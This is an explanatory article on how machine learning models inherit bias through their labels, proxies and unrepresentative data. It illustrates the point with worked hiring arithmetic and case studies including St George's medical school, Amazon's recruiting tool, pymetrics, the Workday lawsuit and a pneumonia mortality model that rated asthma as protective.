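# How machine learning models absorb bias from training data, and why this was slow to get attention

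## How a model takes over the patterns in its data

In machine learning, developers supply examples and a mathematical procedure works out a rule from them, so a programmer doesn't have to write the rule by hand. The result is a model, a function that takes in facts about a case (an applicant's grades, the pixels of a photograph, the opening words of a sentence) and produces a prediction. Banks, hospitals, employers, courts and chatbot makers all use such models. Because the rule comes from the examples, a model picks up whatever patterns they contain, which can include past discrimination, gaps in whom the records cover, and quirks in how people kept them. The documented cases run from a London medical school's admissions program of 1979 to the language models of 2026, and for much of that time the problem drew little attention.

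### Training and loss

In the most common arrangement, each example in the training data has features, which are the recorded facts the model may use, and a label, which is the recorded answer it should reproduce. For a spam filter, the features are the words of an email, and the label records whether a person marked it as spam. For a hiring model, the features come from the application form, and the label may be a past panel's decision.

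A model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, from a handful in a small model to billions in a large one. Training starts with largely arbitrary values for them. It computes predictions for some examples, compares them with the labels, and combines the errors into a single number, the loss. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process, often millions of times. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) define the aim as finding the function f that minimises the average of J(f(x), y), where x is the features, y the label and J the loss. The average is taken over the training data as they are.

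A tiny case shows the arithmetic. Suppose 100 people have identical features, and 77 of them have the label 1 ("accepted") and 23 the label 0. The model has to give all of them the same score s. With squared error as the loss, the average loss is

0.77 × (1 − s)² + 0.23 × s²

and its slope at any s is 2(s − 0.77). Start at s = 0.5. The slope there is −0.54, and a step of one tenth of that, downhill, moves s to 0.554. The next steps reach 0.597 and 0.632. Each closes a fifth of the remaining distance, and s settles at 0.77, which is simply the share of these people whom somebody accepted. (The logarithmic loss that most modern classifiers use settles at the same place.) So a model that developers train on past decisions ends up, for each kind of applicant it can distinguish, with the past rate of acceptance.

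The loss does not depend on why a pattern holds. A hiring panel might make more offers to experienced applicants because they do the work better, and to members of one club because the panelists belong to it. In a model trained on the panel's decisions, a parameter that tracks either experience or club membership lowers the loss, so training keeps both.

### A hiring example

In a hypothetical case, two groups of applicants, A and B, are equal in size and each include 1,000 qualified people. A past panel rejected everyone who was unqualified, and accepted 80% of the qualified applicants in A and 50% in B. A developer then trains a model on the panel's files, using its decisions as the labels. Some schools and employers have built models in much the same way. If the files record each applicant's group, the model's scores for qualified applicants settle at 0.80 in A and 0.50 in B, exactly reproducing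 the panel's gap of 30 percentage points.

The developer notices the problem and deletes the group column, but the data still records membership of a club to which 90% of A and 10% of B belong. The club has no bearing on the job, and the panel never looked at membership. The 1,000 qualified members include 900 from A and 100 from B. The panel accepted 720 of those from A and 50 of those from B, or 770 in all, so the model now gives a qualified member a score of 0.77. The 1,000 qualified non-members include 100 from A and 900 from B. The panel accepted 80 of those from A and 450 of those from B, or 530 in all, so a qualified non-member scores 0.53.

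The average score of a qualified applicant from A is then 0.9 × 0.77 + 0.1 × 0.53, or 0.746, and from B it is 0.554. The gap in scores has fallen from 30 points to about 19, though applying a cut-off can widen it again. The tenth of A outside the club drops from 0.80 to 0.53, which puts it below the tenth of B inside the club, whose score rises from 0.50 to 0.77.

The model learns to use the club column because doing so lowers its loss. Without the column, it has to give every qualified applicant 0.65, the overall acceptance rate, at an average loss of 0.2275. With the column, the loss falls to 0.2131. A feature that carries information about another feature is called a proxy, and here the club is a proxy for the group. The better the proxy, the more of the gap remains in the model's predictions. If a share p of A and a share 1 − p of B belong to the club, the fraction of the gap that remains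 is (2p − 1)². At 99% membership, almost 29 of the 30 points remain, and at 60%, only about one does. The gap disappears only at 50%, where membership carries no information about the group.

### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law or ethics forbids unequal treatment. The simplest remedy is to leave it out of the inputs. This remedy has several names. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists it as "fairness through unawareness", which formally requires that two people whose other features are the same get the same prediction. The club model passes that test. Every qualified member gets 0.77, regardless of group, but group A still averages 19 points more than group B.

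Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, explain that deleting a sensitive field fails because of "redundant encodings", meaning that other parts of the record also encode the deleted fact. They doubt that deleting the fields for sex and romantic interest from a Facebook profile would hide a user's homosexuality, and they cite an earlier study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the preferences of his male friends. In redlining, lenders used addresses in a similar way, refusing whole neighborhoods because the residents were poor or people of color. Dwork and colleagues add that a redundant encoding can lead to discrimination even if nobody knows it exists. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) reports that deleting sensitive fields had found "little favor in the research community" for this reason.

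The developer could also delete the proxy if it were just one club. But the online course text *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* points out that developers cannot always anticipate which features will stand in for the protected one, and that several weak proxies may add up to a strong one. In the hiring example, a single column that applies to 60% of A and 40% of B passes on about one point of the 30-point gap and looks harmless. With 25 such columns, unrelated to each other within each group, counting how many apply to an applicant identifies the applicant's group about 85% of the time, and at least 14 of the 30 points come back. Some proxies, as years of experience may, also matter for the job, and deleting them removes information the employer has good reason to ask about.

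Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, ran a test similar to the hiring example on real records. They used seven datasets, five of them tables and two of them medical images, and withheld the protected attribute from the models. They then changed a share of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, as a prejudiced panel would, and left the test labels alone. They measured the gap between the two groups' true positive rates, meaning the share of people with positive labels whom the model also rates positive.

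Adult is a table from the 1994 US census, used to predict who earns more than $50,000. With the original labels, the gap between men and women was 8 points. It rose to 21 points after the researchers flipped a fifth of the women's positive labels, and to 55 after they flipped all of them. For a collection of chest X-rays, the gap went from 1 point to 9 and then to 48. In two other datasets, one of criminal defendants' records and one of newer census data on employment, even flipping every positive label of the disadvantaged group made no significant difference to the gap.

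The strength of the proxies explained the difference between the datasets. Ceccon and colleagues trained a second model to guess the protected attribute from the remaining features, and scored it by how often it would rank a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so that 0.5 is pure guessing. It scored 0.93 for sex in Adult and above 0.99 in the X-rays, but less than 0.70 in the two datasets where the gap between groups had barely changed. In those two, a model could not tell the groups apart well from the remaining features, and the false labels lowered the true positive rate of the advantaged group too. As the researchers removed the best proxies from Adult one at a time, the gap caused by flipped labels shrank. Deleting a protected attribute therefore helps only to the extent that the other features don't reveal it, and in several of these datasets they revealed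 it almost completely.

### What "bias" means

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained that the rapid growth of fairness research had produced "wildly inconsistent terminology", and "bias" is one example. Statisticians use it to mean systematic error, such as when a bathroom scale always reads a kilo too heavy. If we take the panel's decisions as the truth, the club model has no overall bias in this sense, because its average score for the qualified is 0.65 and the panel accepted 65% of them.

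Machine learning researchers also use "bias" to mean the assumptions that let a learner generalize from its examples to new cases, such as a preference for simple rules or the expectation that similar inputs have similar answers. Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist, argued in 1980 that a learner without any such bias could only look up the examples it had stored. Researchers don't want to remove this kind of bias, because learning depends on it.

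The remaining sense of "bias" is unfairness between groups, which is what the rejected applicants from B would mean by it. Chen and colleagues observe that the literature often uses "bias" and "unfairness" interchangeably. A model that reproduces an unfair record without error is biased in this sense, even though it is unbiased in the statistical sense.

### Where the unfairness enters

Suresh and Guttag object to the phrase "biased data" because it covers too many different faults to help fix any of them. They sort the faults by the stage at which each one enters. Historical, representation and measurement bias enter with the data.

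Historical bias is unfairness in the world, or in past decisions, that the data record accurately. In 2018, women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives, so a representative set of portraits of these executives would show almost only men.

Representation bias arises when a group is too rare in the data for the model to learn it well. ImageNet, a collection widely used to train image classifiers, has 1.2 million labeled pictures. About 45% of them came from the United States and 1% from China. Suresh and Guttag note that even a perfectly representative sample can have this problem, because a group that is 5% of the population is still only 5% of the sample.

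Measurement bias occurs when what is recorded is a less accurate proxy for what was meant to be measured in some groups than in others. For example, if supervisors watch one group of factory workers more closely, they will record more mistakes for that group, even if every worker makes the same number.

One dataset can have several of these faults. The panel's files accurately record what the panel did, so the unfairness in them is historical bias. A developer who treats those decisions as a measure of who was qualified adds measurement bias, because the panel recognised four fifths of the qualified people in A but only half of those in B.

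Distinguishing between types of bias matters because they need different remedies. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many smiles on women's faces. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that predicts job candidates' suitability from human ratings, and it scores women too low. He also collects more data on women, but nothing changes because the new ratings come from the same kind of raters. Similarly, in the earlier hiring example, ten times as many files from the same panel would still show 80% and 50%.

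Ceccon and colleagues went further and removed the disadvantaged group from the training data altogether, which did less damage than the literature had led them to expect. In eight comparisons across their seven datasets, the gap widened significantly in only two, from 8 points to 21 between the sexes in Adult and from 1 to 6 in the X-rays. When they flipped a fifth of the group's positive labels, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap than keeping it in for six of the eight comparisons. Most of those six differences are well within the noise, but there is no sign that adding people with bad labels helped them. The researchers warn against treating this as a reason to neglect inclusion. They advise giving testing priority over training when carefully labeled data from such groups is scarce.

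### Why the usual test misses it

Developers have a standard way to test a model: they split one collection of examples at random, train the model on the larger part, and measure its errors on the rest, called the test set. This reveals whether the model has only memorised its training examples, because memorised answers don't help with new ones. But if a fault runs through the whole collection, a random split puts it in both parts, so the test cannot detect it.

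In the hiring example, the test labels are more decisions by the same panel. The table shows three models' average squared error on qualified applicants, measured first against the panel's decisions and then against the truth, which is always "qualified" for these applicants.

| Features besides qualification | Error against the panel | Error against the truth | Gap between A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
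| none | 0.2275 | 0.1225 | 0 points |
| club membership | 0.2131 | 0.1369 | 19 points |
| group | 0.2050 | 0.1450 | 30 points |

The most unfair model scores best of the three when judged against the panel's decisions, but worst when judged against whether applicants were actually qualified. Breaking the errors down by group is also misleading. The club model gives qualified applicants from B an average of 0.554, while the panel accepted 50% of them, so a developer who trusted the test would conclude that the model scored B too high. Comparing the average scores of A and B reveals the 19-point gap and needs no labels, but it can't show whether the groups differ in merit. That is known here only because it is stipulated in the example.

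*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) found the same reversal in real data. The study used records of 856 school students with two sets of labels: people's guesses about how each student would do, and how the student actually did. Models were trained on the guesses, with various methods for making the predictions fairer. The fairer models were less accurate when scored against other guesses, which is the trade-off researchers commonly report, but more accurate when scored against the actual results. The methods that had done best on the guesses did worse on the actual results. This is one small dataset, and the school results are probably somewhat biased too, but the finding suggests that part of the reported loss of accuracy in fairer models comes from scoring them against biased labels.

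The usual test can also miss errors about groups that are underrepresented in the data. If a group makes up 2% of both the training data and the test set, a model can be wrong about every member and still score 98%. Measuring accuracy separately for each group would expose this, provided the test set includes enough of the group's members. Faulty labels are harder to expose because that takes a second set of labels from another source, and Defrance and colleagues note that datasets with two sets of labels are rare and often small.

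## Selection programs that copied past decisions

A London medical school once automated selection decisions like those of the hypothetical hiring panel described earlier. St George's Hospital Medical School received about 12 applications for each of its 150 places a year. It interviewed roughly a quarter of the applicants and offered places to about 70% of those it interviewed, so it rejected most applicants on their written applications alone, without meeting them. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a computer program to do this initial screening.

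According to *A Blot on the Profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial by Lowry and Macpherson (1988), the program was meant to save staff time and remove inconsistencies in how staff did the work. Franglen studied how the selectors made their choices and kept modifying the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

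Applicants used a national form that did not ask about race. The program deduced race from surname and place of birth, and gave worse scores to women and to anyone it classed as non-Caucasian. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or race. At the school's usual rate of offers, 60 interviews would have led to about 40 places. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995), a *Times Higher Education* article, gives the same maximum of 60 but counts only non-Caucasian applicants.

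### How the program copied the panel

Franglen decided by hand how much each fact about an applicant should count, whereas in modern machine learning a training procedure does this. The steps were otherwise much the same. The panel's gradings were the labels, disagreement with them was the loss, and Franglen changed the program until the disagreement was small. As in the earlier hiring example, a program that marks down the same groups as the selectors will agree with them more closely.

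At St George's, somebody had to write race and sex into the program as separate items, so anyone who read the code or watched the screen could have seen them. A model trained with modern methods could have used surname and birthplace as proxies for race without anyone knowing.

Lowry and Macpherson insisted that the program only passed on the selectors' existing bias. There is good evidence that the selectors were biased. The Independent later reported two surveys of British medical schools. One found white applicants about one and a half times as likely as others to get a place, and the other found a ratio as high as five among students with similar school grades.

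The program may not have reproduced the panel's bias exactly. A correlation of 0.90 leaves about a fifth of the variation in the panel's gradings unexplained, and 0.95 leaves about a tenth, so the program's gap between groups could have been somewhat wider or narrower than the panel's.

Removing inconsistency from grading can also make discrimination worse. Suppose two applicants have identical records, but a penalty for race puts one a point below the interview cut-off, while the other is a point above it. If human readers' grades vary with a standard deviation of two points, the readers will pass the first applicant 31% of the time and the second 69%. A program that reproduces the readers' average grade will always fail the first and pass the second. The gap in scores is still two points, but the gap in interview rates has grown from 38 percentage points to 100. We can't tell from the correlation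 alone how much of this happened at St George's.

### How the bias came to light

Joe Collier, a clinical pharmacologist at the school, described the affair in a blog post, *A Racist Episode*, more than thirty years later. By his account, a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator, raised concerns that the program discriminated. Collier had worked on discrimination for years, and according to a confidential memo he quotes, Evans's line manager told Evans to keep the matter quiet "lest Dr Collier should hear of it".

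Collier knew nothing of the program at the time, but he had noticed a handwritten number on the application forms of students who came for interview. He wrote four letters to the dean asking how the school selected its students. He got one reply, which did not address his concerns.

In November 1986 Collier happened to pass Evans's open door while Evans was processing applications, and saw questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen. He asked Evans to enter the applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19. When Evans changed the entry to female and non-Caucasian, the score became 37. Higher scores were worse, and the school would have interviewed the applicant with a score of 19 but rejected the same applicant with a score of 37. Nothing else in the application had changed, so the 18-point difference came entirely from sex and race. Evans told Collier that race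 counted for much more than sex. Franglen then walked in, and when Collier told him the program was illegal, Franglen replied that it used to be worse.

Collier's audit covered only one application, and the two scores come from his own recollection, but it tested cause directly, which comparing acceptance rates cannot do.

The next day Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that could then investigate breaches of the Race Relations Act. The commission found that the school had practised racial and sexual discrimination, and published its report on 25 February 1988. Four days later a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures (Hansard, 1988). The commission chose not to serve the formal notice that the law allowed. The school scrapped the program, tried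 to trace people it might have harmed, and offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

Accounts of who knew about the bias differ. According to Younge, the school said it did not know that the program included race and that nobody had raised the point when it reviewed the program. But if the memo is accurate, at least one manager had known since 1984. The commission's main criticism was that many staff did not know what the program contained, and that those who did failed to report it.

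The school's student body had also given little reason to suspect bias, since about 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge explains that many non-Caucasian applicants had got in through clearing, in which universities fill leftover places after exam results come out. About 37% of the school's non-Caucasian students had entered that way, compared with 11% of its Caucasian students. They had the grades, but the program had scored many of them too low for an interview.

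The commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the national form. Race had influenced selection even though the form did not ask about it, and the omission had made discrimination hard to measure because nobody knew what share of applicants came from each group. The national admissions bodies began recording applicants' race in 1990.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

By 2014, training procedures could do the tuning that Franglen had done by hand. That year, a team at Amazon began building software to score job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) revealed the project in a Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. The Edinburgh team, which grew to around a dozen people, built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. It trained them on résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men, and taught each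 model to recognize some 50,000 terms.

By 2015 the company had realized that the models were treating men and women differently for software and other technical jobs. The models lowered the scores of résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and of graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills common among applicants, such as the ability to write various kinds of code, because a term on nearly every résumé does little to distinguish applicants. But they gave higher scores for verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

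Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the particular terms it had found. The people who described the project to Reuters were not reassured, because the models might still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. Tens of thousands of terms remained after "women's" was neutralized, including verbs such as "executed" that few engineers would think to put on a list. Many weak proxies can together reveal what a single strong one does.

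The explanation of the bias depends on what label the models learned to predict, which Dastin's report does not specify. If the label was whether Amazon had hired the applicant, a shortage of women would not be enough to produce the penalty. For example, if 900 men and 100 women had applied and Amazon had hired a tenth of each, the word "women's" would not have helped predict who got hired. With that label, a penalty would suggest that recruiters had favored men, or that the word was correlated with something else they disliked. If the models instead scored applicants by their resemblance to the résumés on file, the shortage could produce the penalty without any prejudice among recruiters, because few of those résumés contained the word. Rachel Goodman leans towards this explanation in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties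 Union, arguing that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the makeup of the existing workforce.

Nearly all these details come from five people who spoke to Reuters anonymously, and the detail about verbs comes from only one of them. Amazon declined to comment on the technical problems. It said its recruiters had never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The sources said recruiters had looked at the recommendations but had not relied on them alone. There is no public evidence that any particular woman lost a job because of the tool.

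The sources said that, besides being biased, the program often recommended unqualified people and gave results that were close to random. They said Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017 because executives had lost hope in the project.

### One vendor's models at 156 employers

Many employers now buy screening software from outside vendors, which rarely give researchers access to their data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, used data from pymetrics, a vendor that agreed not to edit or veto the research. The data cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

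The pymetrics tool assesses applicants by how they play 12 or 16 online games, not by their résumés. The company designed the games to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in that role from that of random people in its database. The model then scores each applicant from 0 to 1, and in the study's analysis a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. The model still imitates past decisions indirectly, because it learns to recognize people the employer has already hired. On average the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, which recruiters were then unlikely to consider further.

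Bommasani and colleagues applied the "four-fifths rule" of US employment regulators, under which a group suffers adverse impact if its selection rate is less than 80% of the most selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. With all positions pooled, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from white people, a ratio of 0.90. No group's ratio fell below 0.80, which agreed with the company's own earlier analysis.

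However, pooling the positions can hide a disparity. If 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs, a tool might recommend 60 Black and 50 white applicants for a warehouse job, but 40 Black and 60 white applicants for a finance job. The ratio of Black to white recommendations would be 0.91 overall (100 to 110) but only 0.67 for the finance job. US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, so the researchers did too.

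The researchers found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test, and against Asian applicants in 5.3%, after correcting for the number of tests. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most selected group in each position, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for general readers, describes the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications. A higher share of Black applicants, 31%, applied to at least one of these positions.

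The disparities arose even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model it makes. In a study the company funded, outside researchers had inspected seven models and confirmed that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how the company developed its models, so they could not say where the disparities came from. The employees clients chose as examples may have been a skewed sample, or demographic groups may have differed in how they played the games.

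The summary also states that such tools "increase racial bias", which the study cannot support because it has no figures for how human selectors would have treated the same applicants and no independent measure of which applicants would have done the job well. The finding of adverse impact does not depend on either measure. The study probably undercounts that impact, because only 40% of applicants reported their race and the researchers had to leave out positions where too few did.

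Using one vendor for many employers may create a further problem, because similar models can assess the same person repeatedly. The vendor reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each decision were independent and had a 41.8% chance of rejection, that figure would be about 3%. The study's own calculation, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, also predicts that fewer applicants would be rejected for every position they sought than the researchers observed.

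For comparison, they reanalyzed an experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. The rejections in that experiment did look independent of one another. But the economists had written the applications to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ, and any consistent selector will keep rejecting the weaker ones. So the comparison does not show how much of the repeated rejection comes from companies sharing a vendor.

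The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only to jobs related to those they had actually sought, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

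*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical paper, questions whether sharing an algorithm causes groups to be excluded. It accepts that one algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than many algorithms are to share that bias. But a mix of different algorithms can exclude the group in many other ways, so the total risk need not be lower. Data from a single vendor can't settle this, because they don't include a market where several vendors' models assessed the same people.

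### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in the United States is testing whether the seller of hiring software can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organizations, in February 2023. He said he had applied to between 80 and 100 positions since 2018, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). He alleges that Workday's recommendation system put applicants at a disadvantage because of race, age and disability. He argues that Workday is liable as an agent of the employers who use its software, not as an employer itself (Law and the Workplace, 2025). He also claims that the tools' design reflects employers' biases, which is essentially what happened at St George's. In July 2024 the court allowed the case to go ahead.

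In May 2025 the court let people aged 40 or over join the age claim as a group, on a preliminary basis. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this as a "low bar", and the decision did not establish that the software discriminated. More than 15,000 people have since joined. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday in June 2026. Those claims concerned disability and California employment law.

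The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants with claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the age group as well. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments. Workday contends that the case covers three features, built by two companies on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It says there is no evidence the features ever scored most of the 15,000, and that employers decided whom to reject.

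Workday also points out that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak evidence either way, because most job applications end in rejection or silence, and a tool could change who gets through without changing how many do. Rejected applicants usually can't tell whether software was involved. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained from the case contain no ages.

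The court has not yet ruled on whether the software discriminated. Judge Rita Lin is due to hear both of Workday's challenges on 9 March 2027.

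## A pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

A model can learn a harmful pattern even from records in which nobody treated anyone unfairly. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and at least two of the models learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. The records were accurate, and the asthmatics had probably died less often because they received very good care. But a hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit might have sent home some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

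### Choosing whom to treat at home

Pneumonia put more than 900,000 Americans in hospital in 1987. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) was part of a project to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, where care is cheaper and more comfortable. The study used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals. Each record had 46 findings from around the time of admission, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and whether the patient had asthma. The label was whether the patient died in hospital, and about 11% did.

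The researchers trained eight models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models ranged from simple ones such as logistic regression, which gives each finding a weight and adds up the results, to a neural network with about 600 parameters that took a day to train. The researchers took the patients each model rated safest and measured its error rate as the share of them who had died. When the group rated safest was about 30% of the patients, every model's error rate was below 1.5%. The eight error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other across the range the researchers examined.

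*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which revisited the project, reports a larger difference on another measure, the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one of the project's datasets, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, though on the 14,199 patients the network was only about 0.02 ahead. The network was the most accurate model, which made it a strong candidate for a clinical trial.

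### The asthma rule

Another of the eight methods produced if-then rules that people could read. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe it in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. One example rule rates patients as low risk if they are under 23 and have a blood oxygen reading above 47.5.

Caruana (2017), who worked on the project, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the program produced an unexpected rule that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they had ever had asthma. At the next project meeting, the team asked the doctors about the rule. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real.

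Ambrosino's paper does not print the asthma rule, so we know how it was discovered only from Caruana's accounts. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the same records in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* and found the same pattern. After adjusting for patients' other findings, they estimated that patients with asthma had 20% lower odds of death, and the result did not depend on the type of model. For a patient otherwise at the average risk of 10.9%, that would mean a risk of about 8.9%.

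According to the doctors, people with asthma pay attention to their breathing, so they seek help early when pneumonia makes it worse. Hospital staff know that the combination is dangerous and admit them at once, often to intensive care. The treatment works so well that they die less often than other pneumonia patients. The records showed which patients had asthma and which survived, but none of the 46 findings described the treatment that connected the two. Giving asthmatics lower risk scores reduced the training loss, so the model learned to do it.

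Statisticians call this hidden confounding, meaning that a factor missing from the data distorts the relationship between a feature and the label. In stricter usage, a confounder has to influence both, whereas intensive care influenced survival but was itself a result of the asthma. This is also measurement bias, because the researchers used death in hospital to measure how dangerous the illness would be at home, and that measure was worse for asthmatics than for other patients.

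Cooper and colleagues stated in their paper that they were assuming a patient with a very low probability of dying in hospital would also have a very low probability of dying at home. They knew this was a risk, but they had no data on patients treated at home, and assigning severely ill people to home care at random would have been unethical. They recommended a trial of the finished tool in which only some doctors would have access to it.

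### What the rule could have done

Suppose 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma and 1,000 do not, and their records are otherwise alike. These invented figures show how many would die under each kind of care.

| Patients | Deaths with usual hospital care | Deaths at home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 with asthma | 50 | 250 |
| 1,000 without asthma | 100 | 120 |

All 2,000 were treated in hospital, so a model trained on their records predicts that 5% of asthmatics and 10% of the others will die. The hospital then decides to treat the half with the lower predicted risk, the asthmatics, at home, and 250 of them die instead of the predicted 50. Total deaths rise from 150 to 350. If the hospital had sent the other patients home instead, the total would have been 170. Later records would correct the model by showing that 25% of asthmatics treated at home died, but only after 200 additional deaths.

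Testing the model on held-out patients can't reveal the danger, because those patients came from the same hospitals and received the same care. In the invented example, the model's average squared error on such patients is 0.0688. The error rises to 0.0694 without the asthma column, and would be 0.0890 for a model that gave everyone's true risk at home. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a talk on the same problem, Caruana (2022) pointed out that a model scores better on the test set if it learns such patterns.

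Whether the asthma rule counts as an error depends on how the model is used. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should give asthmatics a lower risk, because they do die less often with that care. Someone deciding whether to withdraw the care needs to know how likely asthmatics are to die without it.

### Why the team gave up its most accurate model

Once the researchers had seen the asthma rule, they could delete it. They assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and they knew ways to repair that too, such as retraining it without asthmatics. They rejected the network because they had no way to find out what else it had learned. In a hypothetical example from Caruana and colleagues, pregnant women with pneumonia also receive especially aggressive treatment, so the network might rate pregnancy as protective and recommend sending them home. The researchers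 would have had no readable rule to alert them to the error.

The team used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but as a single negative weight, which the researchers could set to zero or make positive.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model on the same patients that was both readable and accurate. It has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

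where p is the probability of death, b is a baseline, each fᵢ is a curve for one finding, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of findings. Because the terms are simply added together, a doctor can look at the curve for age or blood pressure on its own and see how much it raises or lowers the risk. The model had 56 terms and an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression.

The asthma pattern was there, and so were two others that the original project had missed. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease both appeared protective. Lengerich and colleagues later put the reductions in the odds of death at more than 30% and 18%. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care. The researchers also found a lower risk among patients with no recorded result for a common kidney test, probably because doctors don't order the test for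 people who look healthy. The original team had been right to worry about unseen rules in the data, although nobody has shown that the old network learned these particular ones.

Readability also affects how developers can repair a model. Caruana argues that removing asthma from the data before training does not solve the problem, because proxies such as wheezing could take over part of its effect. If developers leave asthma in, its curve absorbs much of the effect, and they can then flatten or reverse that curve. Somebody still has to notice that a curve is implausible, and deciding what it should be takes outside knowledge, because hospital records don't show how asthmatics would fare at home.

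*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) turned the chance conversation with the doctors into a procedure. Clinicians ranked groups of intensive-care patients by risk, and the researchers compared the rankings with the death rates in the data. Where the two differed greatly, either the clinicians were wrong or something was missing from the data. One such difference, for patients with low scores on a consciousness scale, led the researchers to discover that whether a patient was on a breathing tube was a hidden confounder.

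### How sure is the explanation?

The 2015 paper states as fact that asthmatics usually went directly to intensive care. In Caruana's 2017 account, the doctors said only that this had probably happened. Neither compares the treatment of asthmatics with that of other patients.

Another possible explanation is that the inflammation typical of asthma helps the body fight infection. *Asthma is associated with a lower risk of sepsis and sepsis-related mortality* tested this hypothesis. According to Healio's *Asthma protects against sepsis, sepsis-related mortality* (2017), the study covered about 227,000 Americans in hospital with pneumonia, urinary infections or skin infections, and those with asthma had 59% lower odds of dying there. But Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues found in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* that asthmatics with pneumonia were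 younger than other patients and died at about the same rate. If biology explains part of the pattern in the Pittsburgh data, sending asthmatics home would be less dangerous than the invented figures suggest, but data on hospital deaths can't separate the two explanations.

The doctors' reasoning has better support from records that include treatments, though for another condition. Lengerich and colleagues studied three versions of an intensive-care database, collected at one hospital over three decades. Too much sodium in the blood is dangerous, yet in all three versions patients with a level above 155 were less likely to die than those at 145. The risk began to fall at 150, the level at which doctors gave more water and electrolytes. A model trained on these records would rate some of the sickest patients as being at lower risk than moderately ill ones.

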